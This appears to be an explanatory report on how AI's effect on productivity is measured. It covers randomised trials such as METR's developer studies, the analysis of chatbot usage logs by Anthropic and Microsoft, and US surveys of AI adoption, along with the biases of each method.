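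Participants in the AI group had to prompt the chatbot at least once, but this may not fully explain their slowdown on easy tasks. When people could choose in another of the experiments, they used AI on 38% of the easy tasks, almost double the 20% that a separate sample had predicted. The last experiment randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or alone before giving them a choice. Those who started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the following tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who started alone, and were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. A few minutes of practice with AI made their judgement slightly worse, but people may still learn over weeks, which Yu and colleagues did not test.

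AI did help in two ways that completion times don't measure. People randomly assigned to use AI reported less mental effort (1.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 for those working alone), although the reduction was again smaller than predicted. They also gave fewer wrong or careless answers, which were discarded: 2.3% of their answers, compared with 4.7% for people working alone. For payroll entries, that difference in errors might matter more than a ten-second difference in time.

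The effort ratings also show why it matters to assign AI use at random. In the randomised experiment, people who used AI reported less effort than those who worked alone. When people chose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort, perhaps because people ask for help more when they find a task hard. A researcher who had only the results from that second experiment could have concluded that AI makes work more tiring.

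### Developers on their own projects

Experiments on programming had mostly found that AI helps. In one that Becker and colleagues cite, developers built a basic web server 56% faster with AI. But that task is a textbook exercise with many solutions online, and most professional programming involves changing a large existing system. In 2025 METR therefore ran a trial on work that developers would have done anyway.

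The 16 participants were experienced contributors to large open-source projects, programs whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had 1.1 million lines of code. They gave the researchers lists of real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. METR paid the participants $150 an hour.

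The developers could use any AI tool they liked. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. They sent each finished change to their project's usual reviewers and reported how long it took, including time spent on any corrections the reviewers asked for. This kept quality standards close to normal, which matters because maintainers often reject AI-written fixes that pass automated tests.

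The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks on which they could use AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Simply comparing average times would give a 34% increase, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, so Becker and colleagues corrected for difficulty using the developers' own forecasts.

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced their time by 20%. Experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a reduction of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

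The developers could usually tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But they misjudged how the tool affected their time. People in the experiments by Yu and colleagues made the same kind of error, though their tasks were sums and thank-you notes rather than changes to a codebase of a million lines.

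One possible explanation for the error is that working with AI feels easier, so the time may seem shorter. People who used AI on simple tasks found the work easier, and some of METR's developers also reported that it took less effort. Yu and colleagues note that how pleasant and demanding a task is affects people's sense of time, but neither experiment tested whether this caused the error.

The screen recordings suggest that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, checking the model's output and waiting. Checking and cleaning up the output took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. They were also idle somewhat more often. They accepted less than 44% of what the model produced, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

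Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- The developers expected too much of AI and so used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, which left less for the model to add.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The model's output was often unreliable.
- The model lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The researchers caution that the trial was too small to show how much any one cause contributed to the slowdown. Inexperience with the tools may have contributed, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down by a similar amount. They also found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

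For each hour of work that developers had forecast, the tasks done with AI contained 47% more lines of code than those done without it. The tasks with AI also took 19% longer, so developers produced about 24% more lines per hour worked. A study that measured productivity by lines of code instead of completion time could have reported the same work as a large gain.

The trial is good evidence that early-2025 tools slowed these developers down on this kind of work, and that the developers didn't notice. Becker and colleagues did not extend the finding to programming in general, and said AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. They also did not expect the slowdown to last as the models improved. A few months later, one participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the models had since become strikingly more capable.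 The participant could believe that AI had slowed them down during the trial, but found it much harder to believe that the newer models would.

The finding about people's judgement has held up better. In May 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR gave reasons to doubt that the gain was that large. But such reports can't be corrected by a fixed amount, because the 39-percentage-point gap between belief and measurement came from 16 people using tools that are now out of date.

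### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they should not be relied on. The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, including ten from the first trial. The new participants came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones.

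| | First trial | Follow-up, returning developers | Follow-up, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2025 | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in task time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates point to a gain, but both intervals include zero, so chance alone could have produced either. Collecting more tasks would have narrowed the intervals but not solved METR's main problem, which was that the people and tasks AI helped most were staying out of the trial.

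After coding agents such as Claude Code became popular in 2025, more developers refused to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks from the study because they did not want to risk doing them by hand. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another said they avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

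An invented example shows how this distorts the result. A developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand. With AI, six take 90 minutes and four take 30. Across all ten tasks, AI reduces the average time from 100 minutes to 66, or by 34%.

| Tasks submitted | Average by hand | Average with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100 minutes | 66 minutes | 34% |
| All but three of the most-helped tasks | 100 minutes | 81 minutes | 19% |
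| None of the four most-helped tasks | 100 minutes | 90 minutes | 10% |

The coin flip is fair in every row, and the measured saving is correct for the tasks the developer submitted, wrong only as an estimate for all of the developer's work. More tasks of the same kind would narrow the interval around 10% without moving it closer to 34%.

Withholding tasks can even make a gain look like a loss. If AI lengthened the six ordinary tasks to 110 minutes, it would still save 22% of the time over all ten tasks. But in a trial that included only those six, the developer would be 10% slower with AI.

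If the developers who decline to take part are the ones AI helps most, their absence skews the results in the same way as missing tasks. METR thinks the lower pay contributed to developers staying away. A developer might agree to do some tasks without AI for $150 an hour but be less willing to for $50. Because the pay changed, part of the difference between the two trials' results may reflect who was willing to take part.

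After the coin flip, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of these. If people give up on tasks that turn out to be long, the average time without AI will be too short, and AI will appear less useful than it is. Some developers also reported that the quality of their work differed depending on whether AI was allowed, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote.

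Agents made the time spent on a task hard to define, because a developer can work on something else while the agent runs. Suppose a developer spends 20 minutes on a task, then fixes an unrelated bug while the agent works on the task for another 40. The task took an hour by the clock but took up only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. A participant who records the full hour will underestimate the gain from AI, and different participants may count the time differently.

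METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound for these developers and that they were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it considered the data very weak evidence of how much faster. Selection seemed to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. However, the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI, whose results would be among the most interesting.

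An outside reanalysis gives a rough idea of how large the bias might be. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 6% speedup for the whole sample. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This fits METR's account, because developers said they withheld tasks with high expected gains, and those tasks did seem to benefit more. The 12% gain is still modest for tasks on which people expected to save an hour or more, which repeats the earlier pattern.

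TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most-helped part of the observed sample, which raised the speedup to about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour large gains and does not present the figure as a best guess. The true speedup could still be higher, because the missing tasks may be unlike any in the data. The most-helped developer in the sample had an estimated speedup of 25%, whereas cutting a task from 20 hours to two would save 90% of the time.

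### Faster at which tasks?

Even if developers submitted everything they worked on, it would be unclear what to compare, because people with AI take on different work. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026) distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work, and shows that the three can differ widely.

In another invented example, a programmer spends 20 hours a week on design discussions, which AI doesn't speed up, and 20 hours on bug fixes, which it makes twice as fast. The old week's work now takes 30 hours, so the programmer is 1.33 times as fast at it. The programmer spends the ten free hours building small internal tools that would have taken 100 hours by hand. Without AI, the new week's work would have taken 140 hours rather than 40, so the programmer is 3.5 times as fast at it.

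The gain in value lies between the two. The programmer could have spent the free hours on more of the old work, so presumably thinks the new tools are worth at least as much. But nobody built those tools when they took 100 hours to build, which suggests they are worth less than 100 hours of the old work. An enthusiastic developer who reports working more than three times as fast and a sceptic who calculates a gain of one third could both be right about the same week.

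Leaving out the withheld tasks makes the measured speedup too small for the work developers do today, as METR argued. But developers might never have attempted some of these tasks by hand, and counting those at their full saving of 90% would overstate how much more useful work gets done. METR (2026) tried to allow for this in its survey by asking about value as well as speed, defining value as what the respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

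### Comparing an older model with a newer one

METR listed several possible changes to its study design. Shorter trials with higher pay would make people more willing to work without AI. Assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or none would remove some of the incentive to withhold particular tasks. However, it would deter even more of the developers who dislike working without AI and make the results less precise. METR could also give everyone the same task, which its first trial had deliberately avoided.

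In November 2026, METR reported a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, that took up this last idea and also dropped the group without AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active human time for the same task, which was to make a program for fine-tuning (giving an existing AI model extra training) run faster.

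People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which METR describes as a 1.8-fold speedup. In the terms of the earlier trials, this is a 45% reduction in time. That is much larger than the 18% reduction for returning developers, but the 18% was measured against working without AI rather than with another AI model.

The design avoids several problems with the earlier trial. Nobody has to give up AI, so people who depend on it have less reason to refuse to take part. Because the researchers choose the task, participants can't hold back the tasks that AI would help with most. Counting only active human time also makes it clearer how to record time when people let an agent work while they do something else.

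Without a group that works unaided, the pilot can't show how much either model adds to what a person could do alone. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast at this task, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast as they would be alone. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down by a third, Fable 5 would make them only about 1.2 times as fast. A reliable figure for Opus 4.6's effect from another experiment would help only if it came from the same sort of task and the same level of performance, because otherwise multiplying the two effects wouldn't make sense.

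Active time excludes the hours the model works alone and the cost of its computing. A person who spends half as much active time on a task may still wait just as long for the result. The time saved is useful to a researcher with other work to do, but it may be worth little to a team that can't continue until the program is ready.

The 1.8 also depends on how progress slows over the eight hours. Suppose that people with the older model cut the program's running time by 48% within four hours and by 50% after eight. If people with a newer model reached 50% after 4.4 hours, the speedup would be 1.8-fold even if they ended the day at 51%. They would save a lot of time, but the finished programs would run at almost the same speed. If progress were steady instead, the same speedup would mean a much better program by the end of the day.

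The main limitation is that the result comes from one task, of a kind that suits AI. Someone making a program faster can run it, see the new time and try again, much as models do in reinforcement learning. METR presents the work as a pilot of a method, in a research note that received less review than its full studies. More participants would give a more precise figure for this program, but a figure for research as a whole would also have to cover work that is harder to score, such as designing new evaluations.

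## What usage logs show and what they cannot show

Experiments measure how much a model helps with a few tasks under conditions that researchers set. Usage logs cover millions of tasks that people chose for their own reasons, but they contain private details such as health problems and business plans, and there are too many for anyone to read. The companies that run the chatbots therefore use a language model to read the logs, and they publish only the totals.

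### From conversations to statistics

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool that Anthropic built to analyse usage logs, since renamed Anthropic Insights. The tool starts with a random sample. For its January 2026 report, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic took a million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer app, and a million exchanges from its API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. All came from one week in November 2025. The Claude.ai sample excluded conversations on plans that Anthropic sells to organisations.

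A model then reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what the user wanted done. The model is instructed to leave out names and other private details. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings, and the standard k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into groups. A model reads some of the answers in each group and writes a title and description. Finally, Anthropic drops groups that contain too few users or conversations, and a model removes any whose description still reveals private information.

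Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the steps with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. One user asked for a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. The model summarised this as a request for a social media caption, and the tool grouped it with similar requests. It then placed that group under social media content, and social media content under digital marketing.

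To test the whole process, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on known topics in 15 languages. The tool put 94% of them in the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. It got 84% right on a second set about harmful topics. Conversations written to fit a category are probably easier to sort than real ones. When people checked summaries of 100 random real conversations, they found that 93% of the summaries were accurate. The most common mistake was leaving out some of the requests in a long conversation that covered several topics.

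In another test, about 10% of raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group, but none of the final descriptions did. The method has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, so Anthropic relies on tests like this. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes an outside test in which specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the descriptions. They could not identify any, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project.

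The minimum group size protects privacy but hides uncommon uses. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of how Clio could leak private information, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. At that minimum, a use found in fewer than one in 20,000 conversations would be too rare to form its own group in a sample of a million. Anthropic merges some small groups, which keeps the conversations in the total but can hide what they were about. After the Imperial test, the company plans to raise its minimums substantially.

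Even when a rare use appears in the results, its frequency is uncertain. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) drew on 250,000 conversations from one week and put requests that broke the company's election rules at about 0.002%. If that is a share of the whole sample, it is about five conversations, and another week could easily have produced two or eight.

Group sizes are also partly arbitrary. Two runs on the same conversations produce different groups, because the model words its summaries differently each time and many topics have no clear boundary. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends having the model choose from fixed categories instead.

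### Matching conversations to jobs

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on AI and work, takes its fixed categories from O\*NET, which lists about 19,000 job-specific tasks. Claude matches each conversation to a task, and each task belongs to an occupation. More than 3,000 tasks appeared in the November 2025 sample. The most common, modifying software to correct errors, accounted for 6% of Claude.ai conversations and about 10% of API records. Computer and mathematical tasks made up about a third of Claude.ai conversations and nearly half of API records.

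Matching a conversation to a type of work shows what the user asked for, not what job the user has. If a nurse asks for help with a small program, the conversation counts towards programming. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Managers made up 23% of those users, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, which suggests that managers use Claude mostly for other things.

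Jobs with the same task name can also differ greatly in size. Correcting errors in software can mean fixing one line or rebuilding a large program. The January report therefore added five measures, based on Claude's answers to nine questions about each conversation. The table shows what the measures cover and gives results for two kinds of request on Claude.ai.

| Measure | What Claude judges | Software development | Personal life management |
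|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | How long a professional would need without AI, how long the task took with AI, and whether the user brought several tasks | 3.3 hours without AI | 1.8 hours without AI |
| Skill level | Years of education needed to understand the prompt and the response, and whether the user could have done the task alone | 13.8 years; 82% could have | 9.1 to 9.4 years; 96% could have |
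| Purpose | Work, coursework or personal use | 64% work | 17% work |
| AI autonomy | How far the user left decisions to Claude, from 1 to 5 | About 3.5 | About 3.5 |
| Success | Whether Claude completed the task | 61% | 78% |

AI autonomy is different from automation. When someone asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French, Claude does the whole task but has few decisions to make.

Anthropic could check these judgements on only a small amount of text. For Claude.ai, a researcher rated conversations that the company had permission to read because users had sent feedback on them. For the API, the researchers used internal and synthetic data. They revised or dropped questions that worked badly, and found that a simple question about success matched human ratings better than a detailed one. Anthropic says the resulting measures point in the right direction but are not exact. People who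 send feedback may be unusually pleased or annoyed, so this check may not show how well Claude judges success in ordinary conversations.

Outside data also support the education estimates, since occupations whose tasks get higher ones do employ more graduates.

The June report sampled conversations continuously rather than over a single week, which showed how much usage can vary by date. Tax questions in the US were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The report also classified what conversations produced, most often explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

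### Why the companies' figures differ

The share of use that is for work varies greatly from one product to another.

| Product | Year of study | Share of use for work |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2025 | 27% |
| Claude.ai | 2026 | 46% |
| Claude API | 2026 | 74% |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | 2026 | 82% to 89% |

*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace chatbot, takes the ChatGPT figure from OpenAI's *How people use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025). The differences make sense because employers provide Microsoft 365 Copilot to their staff, while anyone can use ChatGPT to plan a holiday.

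An earlier Microsoft study, *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), used 200,000 US conversations from January to September 2024 with Bing Copilot, a chatbot for the general public. Half were a random sample, and half were conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The researchers classified conversations using 332 broad O\*NET activities that apply across occupations, whereas Anthropic used job-specific tasks. Each conversation could match several activities.

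They also separated the user's goal from the AI's action. When someone asks how to mend a washing machine, the goal is to repair it and the chatbot's action is to give advice. In 40% of conversations, the goals and actions had no activity in common. The most common goals were learning and communicating, while the chatbot mostly provided and explained information. A study that recorded only goals or only actions would therefore give a different picture of the same conversations.

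Even people don't always agree on which activities a conversation involves. Tomlinson and colleagues measured agreement using kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.51 between two people and about 0.40 between the model and a person. The researchers attribute the disagreement to unclear boundaries between activities.

For the newer Microsoft study, Counts and colleagues classified 175,274 prompts and a separate set of 105,000 conversations, all from February 2026. Requests for information or for improvements to existing text made up almost 60% of prompts. Editing written material accounted for 22% of users' goals, far more than its share of the work that O\*NET describes. This is probably because people in many jobs write, but O\*NET lists editing as an official duty in only a few.

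Counts and colleagues also compared Copilot with the work-related part of ChatGPT use. Writing was the most common use of both, but the shares for seeking information and for practical guidance were almost reversed. About a third of the information people sought from Copilot was about their own company. Copilot can draw on an employer's files, emails and meeting transcripts, so people have reason to ask it such questions. The researchers matched Microsoft's categories to OpenAI's by hand, so small differences between the products may come from the matching.

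A product's design changes how people use the same company's models. According to Anthropic's June report, the typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in Claude's chat and Cowork products, but a single prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent. Among sessions with Sonnet, one of Anthropic's model families, users also left more decisions to Claude in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

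Trends within one product can also mislead. Programming's share of Copilot use fell between June and September 2025, possibly because people moved to AI tools built into their code editors. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that coding was still moving from Claude.ai to the API, where use is more automated. Someone with only the chat records could mistake such a shift for programmers losing interest in AI.

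The number of requests of one type can also grow while their share falls. Requests for information fell from 38% to 33% of Copilot prompts over the same months. If total prompts had doubled in that time (a hypothetical figure), the number of these requests would have risen by 74%.

A change of classifier can also look like a change in behaviour. Between August and November 2025, the share of Claude.ai conversations that Anthropic classed as automation fell from 49% to 45%, while augmentation rose from 47% to 52%. Anthropic had added features that encourage people to work with Claude step by step, but it had also switched to a newer model to classify the conversations. Anthropic says such switches usually have modest effects, but a shift of four or five points is also modest, so it is weak evidence that people changed how they work.

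### Estimating time saved from a transcript

Tamkin and McCrory, both of Anthropic, developed the method of estimating time saved from transcripts alone. It compares Claude's two estimates of how long a task takes:

**time saved = 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI)**

In the January report, the averages for Claude.ai were 15 minutes with AI and 3.1 hours without it, which gives a saving of about 92%. (Averaging the savings of individual conversations could give a different figure.)

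Anthropic used estimates of this kind to project that wide adoption of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over ten years. In its shorter account of the January findings, Anthropic adjusted the savings for Claude's success rate, which lowered the projection to 1.2 points using success rates from Claude.ai and 1.0 using those from the API.

The 92% is far above the gains of 15% to 30% that Bengio and colleagues report from most workplace experiments. Some of this gap is expected, because transcripts cover only tasks people chose to give to AI. Weaknesses in the method could also exaggerate the saving.

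The time a task would have taken without AI can only be estimated, because the task was done with AI. METR has compared Claude's estimates with known times from an earlier study of developers, and early results show a correlation, according to Anthropic (2026). This is evidence that Claude can tell long tasks from short ones, but its estimates could still be too high overall. If Claude estimated every task at twice its true length, the correlation would stay the same. For a task that takes 30 minutes by hand and 15 with AI, the estimated saving would then be 75% instead of 50%.

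Like the developers in METR's follow-up trial, users may also use AI for tasks they would never have attempted without it. Claude estimated that users could not have completed 18% of the software requests themselves.

Task times measured from chat transcripts leave out later corrections, which may be common. Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied Claude conversations and found that people usually adapted what Claude produced. For example, a lawyer might get a draft contract from a 15-minute chat, then spend an hour correcting it in a word processor. If the contract would have taken three hours by hand, the time saved would be 92% based on the transcript alone, but 58% with the corrections included.

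Success is hard to judge from a conversation. A user who stops replying may have what they needed or may have given up. Tomlinson and colleagues cite a test on WildChat in which people barely agreed on whether the AI had completed the task (kappa 0.25). The classifier's agreement with people was also low, at 0.29 and 0.12. Averages over many conversations are more reliable. In the Bing Copilot data, activities with higher estimated completion rates tended to get a larger share of thumbs up (correlation above 0.75).

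The format of the records also affects the success rate. Claude judged 67% of Claude.ai conversations successful but only 49% of API exchanges. Anthropic can analyse API records only one request and response at a time, so a wrong first answer may count as a failure even if the second fixes it.

Multiplying the time saved by the success rate would also ignore the time lost on failed attempts. Suppose AI cuts a 20-minute task to ten minutes but works only 60% of the time. Multiplying gives an average saving of six minutes. But a failed attempt wastes ten minutes and leaves the whole task still to do, so the true average saving is two minutes.

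Success rates in usage logs also depend heavily on which tasks people choose. On METR's benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) of about two hours. In Anthropic's records, the equivalent figure was about 3.5 hours on the API and 19 hours on Claude.ai. Anthropic explains that users can split a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way, and that they bring tasks they are more confident will work. If people stop asking for things that Claude does badly, its success rate in the logs will rise even if the model hasn't changed.

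### Use that leaves no record

A company's logs contain nothing about people who don't use its products, whether they use a competitor's or no AI at all. Someone who uses ChatGPT at home, Copilot at work and Claude for programming appears in three companies' records as three separate users. When people run open-weight models on their own computers, no provider has a log of the conversations. The people who do appear in the logs are not typical of the workforce, which matters for any estimate of AI's effect on jobs.

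The published studies don't cover all of a company's users either. Microsoft's covers only the chat function of Microsoft 365 Copilot, so it misses uses such as clicking a button in Outlook to summarise an email thread. It also excludes educational institutions and data subject to the company's EU storage rules. Anthropic's consumer data excludes organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans, where some of the most work-related use of Claude probably takes place.

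How often people use AI for an activity is a poor guide to how much the activity matters. In November 2026 Anthropic released a study of 207,049 research sessions with Claude. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions and an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time. But the scientists surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis.

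Tamkin and colleagues write that one fundamental limit of their tool is its lack of information about what happens after a conversation. Usage logs can show that more people are asking for help with job applications, but finding out whether those people got the jobs requires other data. The logs also can't establish what a user intended, since a person can misstate their purpose or split a harmful request across several models.

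### What outsiders can check

The companies hold the conversations and decide which totals to publish. Microsoft released its figures for activities and occupations from the Bing Copilot study, but says legal and privacy obligations prevent it from releasing the conversations. Anthropic publishes summary data with its Index. Other researchers can redo the calculations from these totals and try similar classifiers on public conversations, but they cannot check the companies' labels against the private conversations.

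In 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders somewhat more access. The Stanford lab, a lab at the University of Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. They wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them and returned the grouped results. Its contracts let it review the work for privacy, confidential information, research accuracy and anything that could help people break its rules, but the researchers could publish findings it disliked. In each study, Anthropic removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of the result groups it reviewed and told the researchers why. It had chosen research organizations it already had a relationship with.

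The studies showed that the wording of a question can easily create a false finding. Anthropic gives the example of asking Claude for the user's attitude to running in every conversation. Claude might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is sedentary. Similarly, if Claude is asked what went wrong and can't answer "nothing", it will report a problem in nearly every conversation. The tool's instructions also slightly favour group titles that clearly describe harm, so a title can sound worse than most of the conversations in its group.

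The outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data, which contains fewer casual and creative conversations. Anthropic withdrew all results from one Oxford question because it strongly suspected the wording was at fault.

The Stanford lab found that in more than half of conversations, people handed consequential tasks to AI, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. The lab's finding depends on how accurately Claude classified tasks as consequential, and the accuracy figures Anthropic published for its tool cover only how well it describes topics.

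A stronger check would be for people outside the company to read a random sample of conversations, with the users' permission, and label them independently. Anthropic tested its five measures in a similar way on conversations from users who had sent feedback, but the sample was small and one of its own researchers read the conversations.

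## Surveys and official statistics on AI use

An AI company's logs cover only its own users, so they can't show what share of nurses or small firms use no AI. A survey can, because researchers choose whom to ask without knowing who uses AI. If their sample resembles the whole workforce, or they weight the answers to match it, they can estimate how many people use AI through any product, including models that run on someone's own computer.

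Surveys can also record the user's occupation, which chat logs usually lack. Bick and colleagues ask workers for their occupation, show them the ten most important tasks O\*NET lists for it, and ask which they regularly do and which they use generative AI for. The results differ considerably from the logs. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data were classified as editing written material, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. Conversations are classified from their text alone, which often doesn't show that an edit was part of, say, drafting a legal document. The ten most common tasks accounted for 46% to 61% of use in three companies' chat data but only 22% in the survey. However, the survey's task-level rates count a worker who rarely uses AI for a task the same as one who always does.

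### Why a quarter of firms and 40% of workers

Two regular US surveys give different adoption rates. In the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, 25.0% of businesses said they had used AI in the two weeks to November 1, 2026, according to a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In August, 40.5% of workers said they used generative AI for their job, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes results from the national survey that Bick, Blandin and the economist David Deming run.

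Much of the gap arises because the Census Bureau counts firms and the tracker counts people. According to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ only 27% of workers, while the 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees employ 56%. Large firms also use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 23% of those with fewer than ten.

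A hypothetical town has ten firms, one with 910 workers and nine with ten each. The large firm and one small firm use AI, and 400 of their workers use it themselves. In this town, 20% of firms use AI, 92% of workers are at a firm that uses it, and 40% of workers use it themselves.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weighted firms by their number of employees to estimate the share of workers whose employers use AI. In Census data from November 2025 to January 2026, 18% of firms used AI, and those firms employed 32% of workers. But in November 2025, 40.7% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. The two surveys must differ in more than weighting, because if any employee's use counted as use by the firm, the share of workers who use AI could not be higher than the share whose employers do.

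Part of the difference probably comes from who answers. The person who fills in the form for a company may not know whether colleagues use AI, and some employees use chatbots without telling their managers. In late 2025 about a tenth of businesses told the Census Bureau that they didn't know whether they used AI. If that share still roughly holds, excluding those businesses would raise the latest rate from 25% to about 28%. Allen suggests that businesses may also take the question to mean substantial use, which the Bureau originally designed it to measure. The worker survey also includes government employees, whom a survey of businesses doesn't reach.

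Non-response is a problem even for an official survey this large. The Census Bureau sends each round to about 200,000 businesses and was getting about 20,000 responses in late 2025. Weighting can correct for low response rates among small firms or construction companies, but not for firms that ignored the survey because they had no AI use to report.

Executives report a much higher rate. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked roughly 1,000 of them whether their firms used any of seven kinds of technology, including robotics and autonomous vehicles. Weighted by employment, 78% of firms did, and 54% used language models to generate text. Allen considers this survey a good upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools through their employer.

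### The wording and the period

When the Census Bureau first asked businesses about AI in September 2023, 3.7% said they had used it in "producing goods or services", and by late 2025 about 10% did. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to ask about use in "any of its business functions", and the rate rose to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). A factory that used a chatbot only to write job adverts could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. According to Allen, the change raised the rate by 159% in manufacturing and 47% in professional services.

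A survey question that leaves out most AI use can also give a misleading picture of the trend. In September 2025, a widely seen chart of the Census data appeared to show AI use among large companies falling from around 14% to 12%. The chart may have been right about the narrow question, which covered only the production of goods and services, but most people who saw it were interested in AI use more broadly. Under the broader question, about 30% of such companies reported using AI by February 2026 and about 40% by October.

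The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, following an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. The national rate was 24.6% in the last survey with the old term, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two with the new one, so there is no sign yet that the change has confused many people.

The worker survey's main question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", doesn't specify a time period, so a person who tried a chatbot months earlier and gave it up could reasonably answer yes or no. In November 2025, 40.7% said yes, 35.2% had used generative AI in the past week, and 12% had used it every day that week.

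The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, based on a March survey of households. This third official figure seems to contradict both surveys. However, the list of tasks probably reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget, and the Bureau's definition of AI includes voice recognition. Excluding the 30% of those users who had not used AI in the past week leaves 39% of workers. That is almost the same as the 39.2% that FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives for past-week use in the worker survey that spring.

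The polling company Gallup asks people how often they use AI. In August, 32% said they used it at least a few times a week, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

| What the rate counts | Date | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | November 2026 | 25.0% |
| The same, with firms weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
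| Workers who use AI at least a few times a week | August 2026 | 32% |
| Workers who used generative AI for their job in the past week | Spring 2026 | 39.2% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job, no period given | August 2026 | 40.5% |
| Workers who have used AI for at least one of 11 tasks | March 2026 | 55% |
| Firms that use any of seven AI technologies, weighted by employment | November 2025 | 78% |

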